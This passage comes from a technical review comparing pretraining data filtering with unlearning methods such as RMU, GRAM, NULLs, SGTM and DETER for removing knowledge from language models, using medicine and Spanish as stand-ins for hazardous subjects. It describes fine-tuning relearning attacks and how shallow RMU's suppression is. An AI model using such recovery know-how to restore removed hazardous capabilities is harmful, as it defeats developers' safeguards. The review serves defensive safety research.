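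The GRAM experiments used 800-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting GRAM's modules removed a subject nearly as well as filtering did, and one GRAM run replaced five filtered models. After fine-tuning on the removed subject, both the GRAM and the filtered models stayed well behind the unfiltered twin, while a model unlearned with MaxEnt recovered nearly all its performance.

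The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology as the removed subject, and GRAM stayed close to the filtered model at every size. For both methods, the relative gap to the twin widened as the models grew, although the larger models were still better at virology than the smaller ones. The largest models, at 5 billion parameters, are close in size to the Deep Ignorance models, but the team measured next-token prediction rather than answers to questions.

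*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes NULLs, which use no gradient mask. Every layer has some neurons that are always active and a large pool of "sink" neurons. Each source, such as an article, activates its own small random selection from the pool. Other text interferes little with these sinks, so they learn facts specific to the source before the shared neurons can. To remove a source, the developer stops activating its sinks or sets their weights to zero.

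In one test, a model with a billion parameters trained on 3.8 billion tokens of web pages and the seven Harry Potter books, while a filtered model of the same size trained on the web pages alone. Ghosal and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on part of the books and measured the loss on the rest. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the first model's relearning curve closely matched the filtered model's. Fine-tuning reversed NPO, an unlearning method that lowers the probability of target text, within ten steps.

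For this test, the books' sinks were replaced with those of the most similar source. A developer who published the weights would have to erase the sinks, because anyone who knows a source's name can regenerate its selection and switch it back on.

### Text that the labels miss

Cloud and colleagues varied the share of tree stories that were labelled and treated the rest as ordinary stories. Gradient routing did best against filtering when some tree stories were unlabelled. Whenever the labelled share was below 100%, their gradient routing method, ERA, had a higher loss on tree stories, both before and after relearning, than the filtered model, which was trained on every unlabelled tree story.

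Shilov and colleagues studied the effect with text they could label exactly. They had Claude 3 Haiku translate the TinyStories corpus into Spanish and trained 64-million-parameter models on 1.2 billion tokens in the two languages, with Spanish as the withheld subject. This let them build a perfect filter, and then a faulty one by moving some of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled set. When the filter missed 1% of the Spanish, SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than the filtered model at any given level of English performance, and it ended close to the perfectly filtered model. Its English was about as good as that of the model trained with the 99% filter 80% of the way through training.

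They then asked how much of the missed text a model had in effect learned from. They trained ordinary models on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and used their losses to define

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the masked model's Spanish loss) ÷ (Spanish tokens the labels missed).

When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, SGTM's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so its leakage was about 0.7%. A filtered model has 100% leakage by definition, because it learns from everything the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as the labels missed no more than 40% of the Spanish. Leakage was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters.

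Cloud and colleagues attribute such results to absorption. Routing some target text to a set of neurons makes those neurons useful for similar text. The neurons then help predict unlabelled examples, which leaves less error to train the rest of the network. In a separate experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's internal activations, and that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Sacramento and other related words. Shilov and colleagues found more direct evidence by measuring gradients. Unmasked Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did. The difference between the two languages was weak in the other weights, so gradient size explains only part of the effect.

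GRAM gave the same result on realistic subjects. When Roland and colleagues left half of all the training data unlabeled, GRAM removed the sensitive subjects much better than filtering did. Labels were missing at random in all these experiments, but real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous passage in an otherwise ordinary document. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

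### Which filtered model is the gold standard

Cloud and colleagues call data filtering a gold standard and also report beating it. Both claims hold because they refer to different models. The target text F consists of F₁, which the filter found, and F₂, which it missed. A perfect filter produces A(D∖F), which has learned nothing from the target text and is the standard that Golatkar and colleagues defined. A realistic filter produces A(D∖F₁), which has learned from F₂ as any other model would. In their appendix, Cloud and colleagues accordingly tie the term "gold standard" to complete labelling, where the target text has no influence on the weights. Beating A(D∖F₁) shows that a masked model learned less from the target text than the imperfectly filtered model did, but not that it knows less than a model that never saw the target text.

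In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues could compare SGTM with a perfect filter. SGTM came close to that filter but did not outperform it, and they say they would not expect it to. The Wikipedia biology experiment has no perfect filter to compare against, since articles labeled as medicine can contain a good deal of biology. SGTM's penalty there was 99%, against 95% and 96% for the filters. The higher penalty may mean that less biology reached SGTM's weights from those articles, but it may also reflect that the model is slightly weaker in general.

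A reference's contamination depends on the amount of target text the filter missed, as well as the percentage. Spanish made up about 60% of the corpus, so 1% of the Spanish text was about 7 million tokens. The first filter for the Deep Ignorance models missed about 2% of the labelled proxy papers, but proxy text is far rarer on the web, so missing the same percentage there would leave a model much less to learn from. Shilov and colleagues nonetheless expect the problem to grow with scale. They cite research on data poisoning, in which the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. The analogy is loose because planted documents are designed to have an effect.

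A leaky reference can only raise recovery ratios, so a low ratio is safe to act on. If the weak filter had caught more biology text and nothing else about the reference had changed, RMU's ratio of 0.15 could only have been lower. A ratio near or above 1 needs more care because leakage may have inflated it.

Even with perfect labels, a model would still be able to work out some of the answers. On Wikipedia, Ghosal and colleagues treated six million articles as separate sources and compared a model with one article's sinks off to a model trained without that article. For some facts that appeared only in that article, the retrained model still ranked the correct answer above the wrong ones. The researchers call these inferred facts because the model can derive them from shared knowledge or a similar article. The NULLs model also retained them, which is correct if the aim is to match retraining.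 For a hazardous subject, though, these inferred facts limit both filtering and masking. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, says that some dual-use knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither method can separate them cleanly.

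## Medical text as a stand-in: filtering by document and by token

Most of the filtered models described so far were trained on corpora from which whole documents had been removed. A document filter keeps or deletes each document whole, even though a document may mix target text with ordinary text. If a long article on farming contains one paragraph about a disease, the model either learns from that paragraph or loses the text on farming as well. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared document filtering with two filters that act on individual tokens. They then ran a relearning test on the filtered models and on models unlearned with RMU.

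A language model can learn from short fragments of text. In 2019, Alec Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 had picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in the English documents they trained it on.

### Why medicine and biology

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. They needed a subject that small models can learn and existing exams can test, so they chose medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Biology represents the knowledge a developer would want to keep, because it overlaps with medicine much as ordinary biology overlaps with hazardous biology.

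The definition of medicine mostly follows the topics in the exams. It includes symptoms and treatments, human physiology, virology, immunology, neurology and medical genetics. It leaves out psychiatry, pregnancy, public health and epidemiology, along with biochemistry and genetics that have no medical use. The filter therefore keeps text about how an epidemic spreads through a city but removes text about the virus that causes it.

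The models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because in early experiments on general web text even models with 1.8 billion parameters did badly on medical exams, so a filter would have had little measurable knowledge to remove. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute.

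Medicine is far more common on the web than biothreat material. The document classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, while the most precise biothreat filter used for the *Deep Ignorance* models removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents. Documents about other things should also contain fewer stray sentences about a rarer subject, so the advantage of token filtering could be smaller for biothreat material.

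### Labelling single tokens

Labelled documents are easy to find, but nobody had labelled individual tokens as medical. Rathi and Radford made token labels with a published sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's internal activations into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. The labelling took three steps.

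1. Claude 3.5 Haiku described what each feature responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical ones.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of the 600 features responded to it very strongly, at four or more standard deviations above their average.
3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until the labels stopped changing. The step matters for phrases such as "insert the catheter", in which only the last word is medical by itself.

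Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used these labels to train a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical. Whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term depends on the words on both sides of it. They therefore trained two 224-million-parameter language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and fitted a linear classifier to their combined activations.

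On web pages, the token classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are medical) and recall (the share of medical tokens that are flagged). The same kind of linear classifier on ModernBERT-Large, the larger model that O'Brien's team fine-tuned for its biothreat filter, scored 0.812. The document classifier used the same pair of language models, with labels from Claude Sonnet 4, and scored 0.941. All these scores measure agreement with automatic labels, which contain errors.

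### Three ways to filter

Document filtering deletes every document that the document classifier marks as medical. The two token filters keep all the documents but change how the model learns from them.

Loss masking leaves the text intact but gives the model no credit for predicting medical tokens. If mᵢ is 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other, the training loss is

L = −Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) · log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

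Token removal uses the same loss and also replaces each medical token in the text with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. In the invented sentence "The clinic moved to Leeds in 1950 and treated asthma with inhalers," loss masking lets the model read every word but doesn't train it to predict "asthma" or "inhalers". With token removal, the model reads "The clinic moved to Leeds in 1950 and treated [placeholder] with [placeholder]."

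Loss masking keeps sentences coherent, which helps the model predict the harmless words that follow a medical one. But those predictions also train the model to use the medical words before them. Rathi and Radford warn that the model may develop useful representations of medical words this way. A loss-masked model therefore doesn't quite meet the definition of a filtered model, because the target text still influences its weights. Token removal comes closer, although the placeholders mark where the medical text was.

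The corpus suits token filtering because many of its documents mix medical and other text. About 23% of the documents contain no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens are medical. In the remaining 40% or so, up to a tenth of the tokens are medical, and a document filter must either keep those tokens or remove the whole document. In the documents that the document classifier marked as medical, only half the tokens are medical according to the autoencoder labels.

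Rathi and Radford measured how filtering out medical text affects a model's knowledge of biology. They trained 521-million-parameter models at many filter settings, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At any given level of medical loss, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology papers than the document-filtered ones. A researcher who wants a reference model that lacks medicine but still knows biology would do better with token filtering.

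### Measuring lost capability in compute

It is hard to judge how much knowledge a given rise in loss represents. Rathi and Radford convert the rise into compute. Let L_f(C) be the medical loss of a filtered model trained with compute C, and L_b the corresponding curve for unfiltered models. The compute slowdown is

S(C) = C / C_b, where L_b(C_b) = L_f(C).

S is the factor by which a developer could cut the compute for an unfiltered model and still match the filtered one on medical text. Shilov and colleagues reported the same comparison as a percentage, and their 95% compute penalty corresponds to a slowdown of 20.

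At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 times, and token removal gave one of more than 7,000 times. When training text grows in proportion to a model's size, compute grows roughly with the square of the size. By that rule, the document-filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model was about as good as one with 22 million.

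The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, which would allow a direct comparison only up to about a 900-fold slowdown. The 7,000-fold figure therefore seems to come from extending the unfiltered curve beyond the models the researchers trained, and its exact value is uncertain. Token removal would still outperform document filtering by a wide margin even if the true figure were several times lower.

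Slowdown also grows much faster than loss. Suppose the unfiltered loss follows L_b = a · C^(−α), with an illustrative exponent α of 0.1. A filtered model with a 10% higher loss then has a slowdown of about 2.6, and one with twice the loss has a slowdown of about 1,000.

Both kinds of filtering caused a larger slowdown in larger models. Rathi and Radford trace this to the slope of the loss curves, since the medical loss of filtered models falls more slowly with scale. If the filtered loss is b · C^(−β), solving for C_b gives

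S(C) = (b/a)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α),

which grows with C whenever β is smaller than α. Filtered models still improve with size, but their twins improve faster, as Roland and colleagues also found with virology.

### Exams and open questions

Comparing models by their loss on medical papers may favour loss masking, because masking directly changes the predictions that this loss measures. For a fairer test, Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions, then tested them on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the United States medical licensing exam. The filtered models scored near chance on both. Smaller models, including unfiltered ones, were too weak for these tests to be informative.

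The filtered models did about as well as the twin on MMLU's questions outside biology and medicine, and token filtering slightly lowered the biology score. By this measure, the damage to neighbouring knowledge was small, but exam scores are a coarse test. For example, the document-filtered model scored near chance on some of the medical exams, although its loss matched that of a fairly capable unfiltered model.

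The researchers also trained chat versions of the models, asked them common health questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, and up to twenty times rarer by one of the two reported figures. Document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all the filtered models partly took "cold" to mean temperature. The filtered models responded to general instructions almost as well as the twin, though that result comes from a single run.

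### Relearning compared with RMU

For the relearning comparison, Rathi and Radford made an unlearned model at each size with RMU. In symbols, the method's two-part objective is

‖h(target text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²,

where h stands for the activations at the model's middle layer, h₀ for the same activations before unlearning, and u for a random vector. They set c to 20 and α to 100 for every model. The target text came from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and the other text from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. They updated part of the middle layer and of the two layers before it for 1,000 steps, well past the point where the method's effect on target text began to level off.

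Old books contain little modern biology, so the second term did little to protect the models' knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine. The RMU models may therefore be worse at biology than a more careful version would be.

Next, they fine-tuned every model on PubMed papers until its loss on medical text fell to that of the unfiltered model of the same size, the threshold that defines a recovery budget. They tried a range of learning rates on each model and kept the one that reached the threshold in the fewest steps. They didn't try rewriting the weights as Rosati and colleagues did, so some of the models might have been able to reach the threshold faster.

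At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masked model needed 3 times as many, and the token-removal model needed 13 times as many. The recovery ratios in the table follow from these figures.

| Filtered model used as the reference | Its recovery budget (RMU = 1) | RMU's recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 0.67 |
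| Loss masking | 3 | 0.33 |
| Token removal | 13 | 0.08 |

Before fine-tuning, the RMU model had the highest medical loss, three times that of the token-removal model. Its loss then fell steeply within a couple of steps, while the filtered models' losses fell gradually. RMU had probably suppressed the medical knowledge without removing it, which would explain why the model follows the same pattern as Model X in the lighthouse example.

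The gap between the two filters is much larger on one measure of lost capability than on the other. Token removal's compute slowdown was more than 200 times that of document filtering, but its recovery budget was only about 9 times as large. The slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered model that would do equally badly on medicine, and that weaker model would also be bad at everything else. In the relearning test, the filtered model starts with the English and general science of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, which probably makes medicine much easier to learn.

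### How the gap changes with size

Rathi and Radford plotted each recovery budget as a share of pretraining compute. The share fell as the models grew, for both the filtered models and RMU. Part of the decline comes from the measure itself, because the largest model had about 30 times as much pretraining text as the smallest, and a constant number of fine-tuning tokens would be a smaller share for larger models.

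The comparison between methods doesn't depend on that choice, since models of the same size had the same pretraining compute. As model size increased, RMU's share fell faster than any filtered model's, so its recovery ratio fell against all three references. The researchers expect the gap to keep widening. If they are right, testing on small models makes RMU look better than it would be in large ones, and an evaluator can't apply a ratio measured at one size to another.

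The trend may be flawed because RMU used the same settings at every model size. Glarou and Jaggi point out that activations differ in magnitude from model to model, so a fixed c is in effect a different intervention in each. RMU might have held up better in the larger models if it had been tuned separately for each size. When Glarou and Jaggi re-ran these baselines at up to a billion parameters, token removal again outlasted document filtering, though by less. Their RMU results aren't comparable because they applied RMU to an already filtered model.

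Filtering might also lose its advantage in much larger models. Rathi and Radford say a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from examples in a prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Unfamiliar words

Another experiment offers evidence on why token removal makes relearning so slow. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the twin and rarely refused ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the twin. The document-filtered model did not learn the distinction well and refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions.

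This differs from the studies of toxic text, in which filtering sometimes made models harder to control. The researchers think refusing a filtered subject is easier because the model only has to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Linear classifiers fitted to the models' activations support this. They distinguished medical text from other text almost as well in the filtered models as in the twin. But in small token-filtered models they were much worse at distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers, which requires some knowledge of medicine.

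If medical words are unfamiliar to the token-removal model, it may use part of its recovery training to learn to read them. A document-filtered model still sees many of these words in novels and newspapers, as a person who never studied medicine would. The token-removal model could therefore be slower to teach than a model that lacked only medical facts, and a recovery ratio measured against it would then be too low.

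### No single yardstick

The same RMU model has a ratio of 0.67 when compared with the document-filtered model and 0.08 when compared with the token-removal model. The first ratio would suggest that unlearning did about two-thirds of what filtering does, and the second that it removed almost nothing, even though both comparisons use a filtered model of the same size and the same relearning test.

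The choice of reference also affects how one filtered model compares with another. Measured against token removal, the document-filtered model has a recovery ratio of about 0.12. This is slightly below RMU's 0.15 against the weak document filter in the Wikipedia experiment of Shilov and colleagues, where RMU clearly seemed to have left the knowledge in place. But the document-filtered model never had a body of medical knowledge that was later suppressed. It learned a little from the text its filter missed, and it knew enough of the vocabulary to learn the rest quickly.

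Document filtering and token removal probably bias RMU's ratio in opposite directions. The document-filtered model has read the medical passages that its filter missed, which raises the ratio. The token-removal model lacks medical vocabulary as well as medical facts, which lowers it. If those are the main errors, the ratio against a model that lacked only medical knowledge would lie between 0.08 and 0.67. That whole range is below 1, so the finding that RMU leaves some knowledge behind doesn't depend on the choice of reference.

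Results can differ widely even between two document filters. RMU's ratio was 0.15 on Wikipedia biology and 0.67 here. The trend with model size can't explain the higher ratio here, because the ratio should fall as models grow, and this 1.8-billion-parameter model is about seven times as large as the Wikipedia one. The two experiments also differed in subject, corpus, RMU settings and the amount of target text the filter missed, and nobody has tested these factors one at a time.

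The strength of a reference also depends on classifier quality. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the token labels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold so that it removed more text, but this made the models worse at everything else, which is a drawback for a reference as well as for a safeguard.

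Filtering only the later part of pretraining, starting from a partly trained unfiltered model, would take less compute than a full filtered run but produce a much weaker reference. When Rathi and Radford began loss masking 40% of the way through training, the filter was about ten times less effective than one applied from the start.

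## DETER: models that relearn more slowly than filtered ones

In the comparisons so far, unlearned models mostly relearned the target faster than filtered ones, and the best gradient-masked models took about as long. Glarou and Jaggi, of EPFL, built models that take much longer than filtered ones. Their method, DETER, pretrains a model on a filtered corpus and periodically trains it to predict some of the removed text badly.

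### Gradient ascent between pretraining steps

The setting comes from Rathi and Radford. Medicine is the subject to remove, biology is the neighbouring subject to keep, and FineWeb-Edu is the corpus. The models have 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The procedure has four steps.

1. Score every document for medical content with a classifier, and remove the highest-scoring documents until they account for 20% of the corpus's tokens.
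2. Keep the most medical of the removed documents, equal to 5% of the original corpus, as a suppression set.
3. Pretrain the model on the remaining 80% in the ordinary way.
4. After every 50 pretraining steps, take one step of gradient ascent on a batch from the suppression set, at five times the current learning rate (three times for the largest model).

A suppression step is an ordinary training step with the sign of the loss reversed, so it makes the words that occur in medical documents less probable. At the batch size Glarou and Jaggi used, the largest model took about 63,000 pretraining steps, and its 1,250 suppression steps added about 2% to the compute.

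DETER omits RMU's retain term because the 50 ordinary training steps between suppressions repair much of the damage. In a test with a related objective, adding a retain term raised the compute for each suppression from the equivalent of 1 pretraining step to 3⅓ and hardly changed the result.

Glarou and Jaggi set the two cut-offs for different purposes. The 20% cut catches 99% of the medical documents in a labelled test set, but fewer than half of the documents it removes are medical. About 94% of the documents in the 5% cut are medical, although it contains only about half of all the medical ones. Precision matters more for the 5% cut because an ordinary document in the suppression set would train the model against useful material.

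The filtered model trained on the same 80% of the corpus with no suppression steps, and it provides the denominator of the recovery ratio. A DETER model is not a filtered model, because its training used the target text, though only to make it predict that text badly.

### Recovery budgets at four sizes

Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until its loss on other PubMed papers fell to that of the unfiltered twin. They measured the loss after every step of 40,960 tokens. They averaged three fine-tuning runs but pretrained each model only once. The table gives recovery budgets in millions of tokens and their ratios to the filtered model's budget.

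| Parameters | Filtered model's budget | DETER's budget | DETER's ratio | Token filtering's ratio | RMU's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3.05 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4.07 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 13.53 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20.36 | 2.16 | 1.47 |

At the largest size, the DETER model needed about 20 times as many tokens as the filtered one. The ratio grew with size mainly because the number of tokens DETER needed rose more than fivefold, while the number the filtered model needed fell slightly. The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because Glarou and Jaggi weakened the suppression and hid more tokens in the token-filtered model at that size. The jump to 13.53, however, came under unchanged settings.

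All of these budgets are small. The largest filtered model recovered after about 50 passages of 2,048 tokens, and the DETER model after about 1,000, or 0.010% of its pretraining tokens. Because the filtered model took only about two and a half fine-tuning steps, the ratio between the two budgets is imprecise. It would be about 25 if the filtered model had taken two steps and 17 if it had taken three.

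The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects the ratio. The main experiments used Muon for both pretraining and the attack. With the more common AdamW and the same training data, the smallest filtered model needed 0.27 million tokens instead of 0.13 million. DETER's ratio fell from 3 to about 2, partly because the AdamW version used weaker suppression. A filtered model's recovery budget thus depends on how the developer trained it as well as on what they removed.

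### The cost to biology and general ability

The next table shows the change in loss for the largest models, before any fine-tuning, relative to their unfiltered twins. General text means held-out web pages that passed the filter. The other columns cover the correct answers to exam and reference questions, under cloze evaluation.

| Model | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
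|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| RMU on the filtered model | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

DETER's biology loss is 0.59 above the twin's, so it typically gives each token in a correct biology answer about 55% of the probability the twin does, compared with 64% for the filtered model. For medical answers, the figures are under 2% for DETER and 28% for the filtered model. DETER's damage to biology at this size is therefore a modest addition to the filter's, and smaller than the damage from token filtering or RMU. The damage was larger in the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, where DETER's biology loss was 1.01 above the twin's, about double the filtered model's increase.

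Checks of this kind are necessary because a broken model can produce a misleading recovery time. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a model unlearned with a method called SCRUB regained the forgotten material within four or five passes through the re-exposure data but scored 0% on the material it should have kept. DETER's general losses before the attack rule out damage on that scale, but the attack itself caused some. By the time the 521-million-parameter DETER model reached the PubMed threshold, the gap between its loss on general questions and the twin's had grown from 0.28 to 0.71, while the filtered model's gap had grown from 0.06 to 0.15.

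Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression started, adjusting its strength to keep general loss about the same. At 521 million parameters, starting 60% of the way through pretraining gave a ratio of 16.01 instead of 13.53, but raised the biology loss from 0.70 to 1.02 above the twin's. They suggest that early in training a model has not yet separated the features that support medicine from those that support other subjects, so gradient ascent damages both. They also suggest that larger models may separate these features sooner.

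### What reaching the PubMed threshold involves

The filtered models recover in two or three steps partly because they start close to the threshold. At the largest size, the filtered model's PubMed loss was only 0.21 above the twin's. The twin had learned from web pages, with no special training on PubMed, so a model can close a gap that small by picking up the layout and vocabulary of research papers without learning much medicine.

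The medical questions point the same way. Glarou and Jaggi recorded each model's loss on them at the moment it reached the PubMed threshold, for the three smaller sizes. At 521 million parameters:

| Model | Medical questions before fine-tuning | At the PubMed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| RMU on the filtered model | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| DETER | +5.33 | +2.32 |

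The filtered model had recovered by the definition of a recovery budget, yet it was slightly worse at medical questions than before. None of the four models was close to the twin. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment shows how much the threshold matters. Their filtered model, a quarter the size of the largest one here, needed 85 million tokens of biology to match its twin on the kind of text the twin had studied in pretraining. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the budget here was hundreds of times smaller, which suggests that matching an untuned twin on PubMed is much easier than relearning a subject.

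The ratio of 20 compares how long two models took to predict PubMed papers as well as the twin does, but neither had regained the twin's medical knowledge when it reached that point.

Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning attack on their two largest models to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, which is 8 million and 16 million tokens. At the end, the DETER models were still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones, and by a wider margin at the larger size. Their advantage over the token-filtered models disappeared at both sizes, and sooner at the larger one. Each curve comes from a single fine-tuning run, but the results suggest that further fine-tuning removes DETER's advantage over token filtering, while its advantage over document filtering lasts longer.

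Glarou and Jaggi did not combine the two methods, but they expect token filtering would help in large models. Such models may have enough capacity to learn medicine from scattered sentences in the retained documents while also learning to predict the suppression set badly.

### Why RMU outlasted the filter here

RMU's ratio was between 1.34 and 1.47 in these experiments, so RMU slowed relearning more than filtering alone did. Rathi and Radford found the opposite at 1.8 billion parameters, where the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model did to relearn.

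The likely reason is that the two teams applied RMU to different models. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to the finished filtered model. Rathi and Radford don't say explicitly which model they started from, but they present RMU as an alternative to filtering, which implies they used the unfiltered twin. That would also fit their result better, since RMU probably wouldn't make a model that already lacked the medical text much quicker to teach.

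Undoing RMU returns a model to roughly where it was before RMU. The twin was at the recovery threshold, so an attacker only has to reverse the suppression. The filtered model was above the threshold, so the attacker must also do all the fine-tuning it needed without RMU. If the tokens needed for these two steps simply add up, subtracting the filtered model's budget without RMU from its budget with RMU gives the number needed to reverse the suppression. The difference is 0.04 or 0.05 million tokens at all four sizes, or about one step of fine-tuning.

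This arithmetic also gives a rough check on the earlier study. If reversing RMU takes about one step and the filtered model needs two or three, an RMU-treated twin should recover in a third to a half of the filtered model's budget. Rathi and Radford's figure was two-thirds. Both figures have the RMU-treated model recovering faster than the filtered one, and the gap between them may arise because Rathi and Radford used larger models and a different optimizer and didn't tune RMU separately for each size.

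The medical questions support the same account. At 521 million parameters, RMU raised the loss on them to about 4 points above the filtered model's, but by the time the model reached the PubMed threshold, its loss was within 0.1 of the filtered model's. The LessWrong post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* suggests why RMU is so easy to reverse. It compares the activations of an RMU model with those of the original on hazardous prompts and finds that they start to differ sharply at layer 8, where RMU had applied its training objective. RMU leaves the earlier layers mostly unchanged.

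Glarou and Jaggi compared RMU with DETER fairly. They used as many medical tokens for RMU as for DETER, searched over RMU's settings, and chose the configuration that took longest to undo, even when it harmed general ability more than DETER did. Changing the optimizer for the unlearning step didn't help. Circuit breaking and two other methods, which they tested with AdamW, took less time to undo than RMU.

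RMU's ratio is therefore below 1 on the twin and above 1 on the filtered model, although the suppression is about equally shallow in both. An evaluator who saw only the ratio of 1.47 might conclude that RMU removes knowledge more effectively than leaving the material out of pretraining.

### Slower than a model that never learned

The largest DETER model has a ratio of about 20, which makes it an extreme case of Model Z in the lighthouse example. There are two broad explanations. The filtered model may have kept some medical knowledge that the DETER model lacks, which would make the denominator too small. Or DETER may have changed the weights in a way that makes medicine harder to learn.

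The filtered model certainly learned some medicine, because its filter let through about 1% of the medical documents and the medical sentences in documents on other subjects. The token-filtered model gives a rough measure of how much this matters, since its training hid medical words wherever the classifier found them. At the largest size, it needed 0.23 million tokens to relearn, a little over twice as many as the filtered model, and DETER needed nine times as many as the token-filtered model. Token filtering also misses some medical text, so this comparison doesn't set a firm limit, but leftover text is unlikely to explain most of the 20-fold difference between DETER and the filtered model.

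The losses before fine-tuning support the second explanation. The 521-million-parameter DETER model's PubMed loss was 11.10 higher than the twin's, while the filtered model's was 0.23 higher. A model that had only missed the medical documents would have a loss close to the filtered model's. The DETER model gives the words in medical papers far less probability than the filtered model does, so it has learned to avoid them.

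Avoiding the right words can be evidence of knowing them, just as a student who gets every true-or-false question wrong must know the answers. Gradient ascent on medical documents might teach a model which words belong in a sentence while teaching it not to produce them. Or it might simply make all medical vocabulary improbable in any medical context, which requires the model only to recognize the subject. The damage spread to PubMed papers and exam questions outside the suppression set, which fits the second explanation, but Glarou and Jaggi ran no test that would distinguish the two.

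A high starting loss doesn't by itself make a model slow to recover. RMU raised the largest filtered model's PubMed loss to 4.05 above the twin's, but about one step of training undid it. DETER's optimizer keeps one set of running averages of past gradients for pretraining and another for suppression. When Glarou and Jaggi used one set for both in a 113-million-parameter model, its PubMed loss rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, and its loss on biology papers rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57. The recovery ratio was still 1.62, compared with 1.66 for separate sets, and nearly all of the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of the attack.

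Timing mattered much more. Glarou and Jaggi took a filtered model of 521 million parameters after pretraining and applied gradient ascent on the same medical documents, with a term to keep its predictions on other text unchanged. Its recovery ratio was 1.06, against 13.53 when the ascent steps were spread through pretraining. Both models had trained against the same documents, so the material alone can't explain the difference. A model suppressed during pretraining may build the rest of its knowledge around the suppression, making the suppression hard to reverse with a few steps of fine-tuning.

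Some of the alternative objectives that Glarou and Jaggi tried in their smallest model aimed at something like ignorance. One trained the model to imitate, on medical text, its own predictions from 5% of the way through pretraining, when it knew little more than which words are common. Its recovery ratio was about 1.4, compared with almost 2 for gradient ascent, which penalizes correct predictions and reduced performance on general text by a similar amount. Imitation gave less resistance to relearning, as one would expect if the extra resistance came from an obstacle and not from a more complete absence of knowledge.

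The survey *Machine Unlearning* warns that a ratio of this kind, the Anamnesis Index, may reflect large changes to a model's parameters when it is well above 1. Such changes are a sign of over-unlearning, and they can make private data more accessible to an attacker because a conspicuous change reveals what the developer tried to hide. A DETER model's loss on medical text would similarly show anyone which subject its developer had suppressed, although for hazardous biology that is rarely a secret.

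Glarou and Jaggi leave the cause open. They propose comparing the models' internal representations to see whether the models differ in how much target knowledge remains or in how they organize it alongside the knowledge to keep. Two simpler tests would also help. The first is the control from *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on text unrelated to the target. If a DETER model's medical loss fell toward the filtered model's after training on, say, legal documents, then any training would weaken the suppression. The second is to rewrite the weights without changing the model's answers, as Rosati and colleagues did. If a rewritten DETER model learned medicine much faster, the factor of 20 would depend on the attacker not altering the weights before fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi searched widely over learning rates but report neither test.

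## Filtered models at Anthropic and OpenAI

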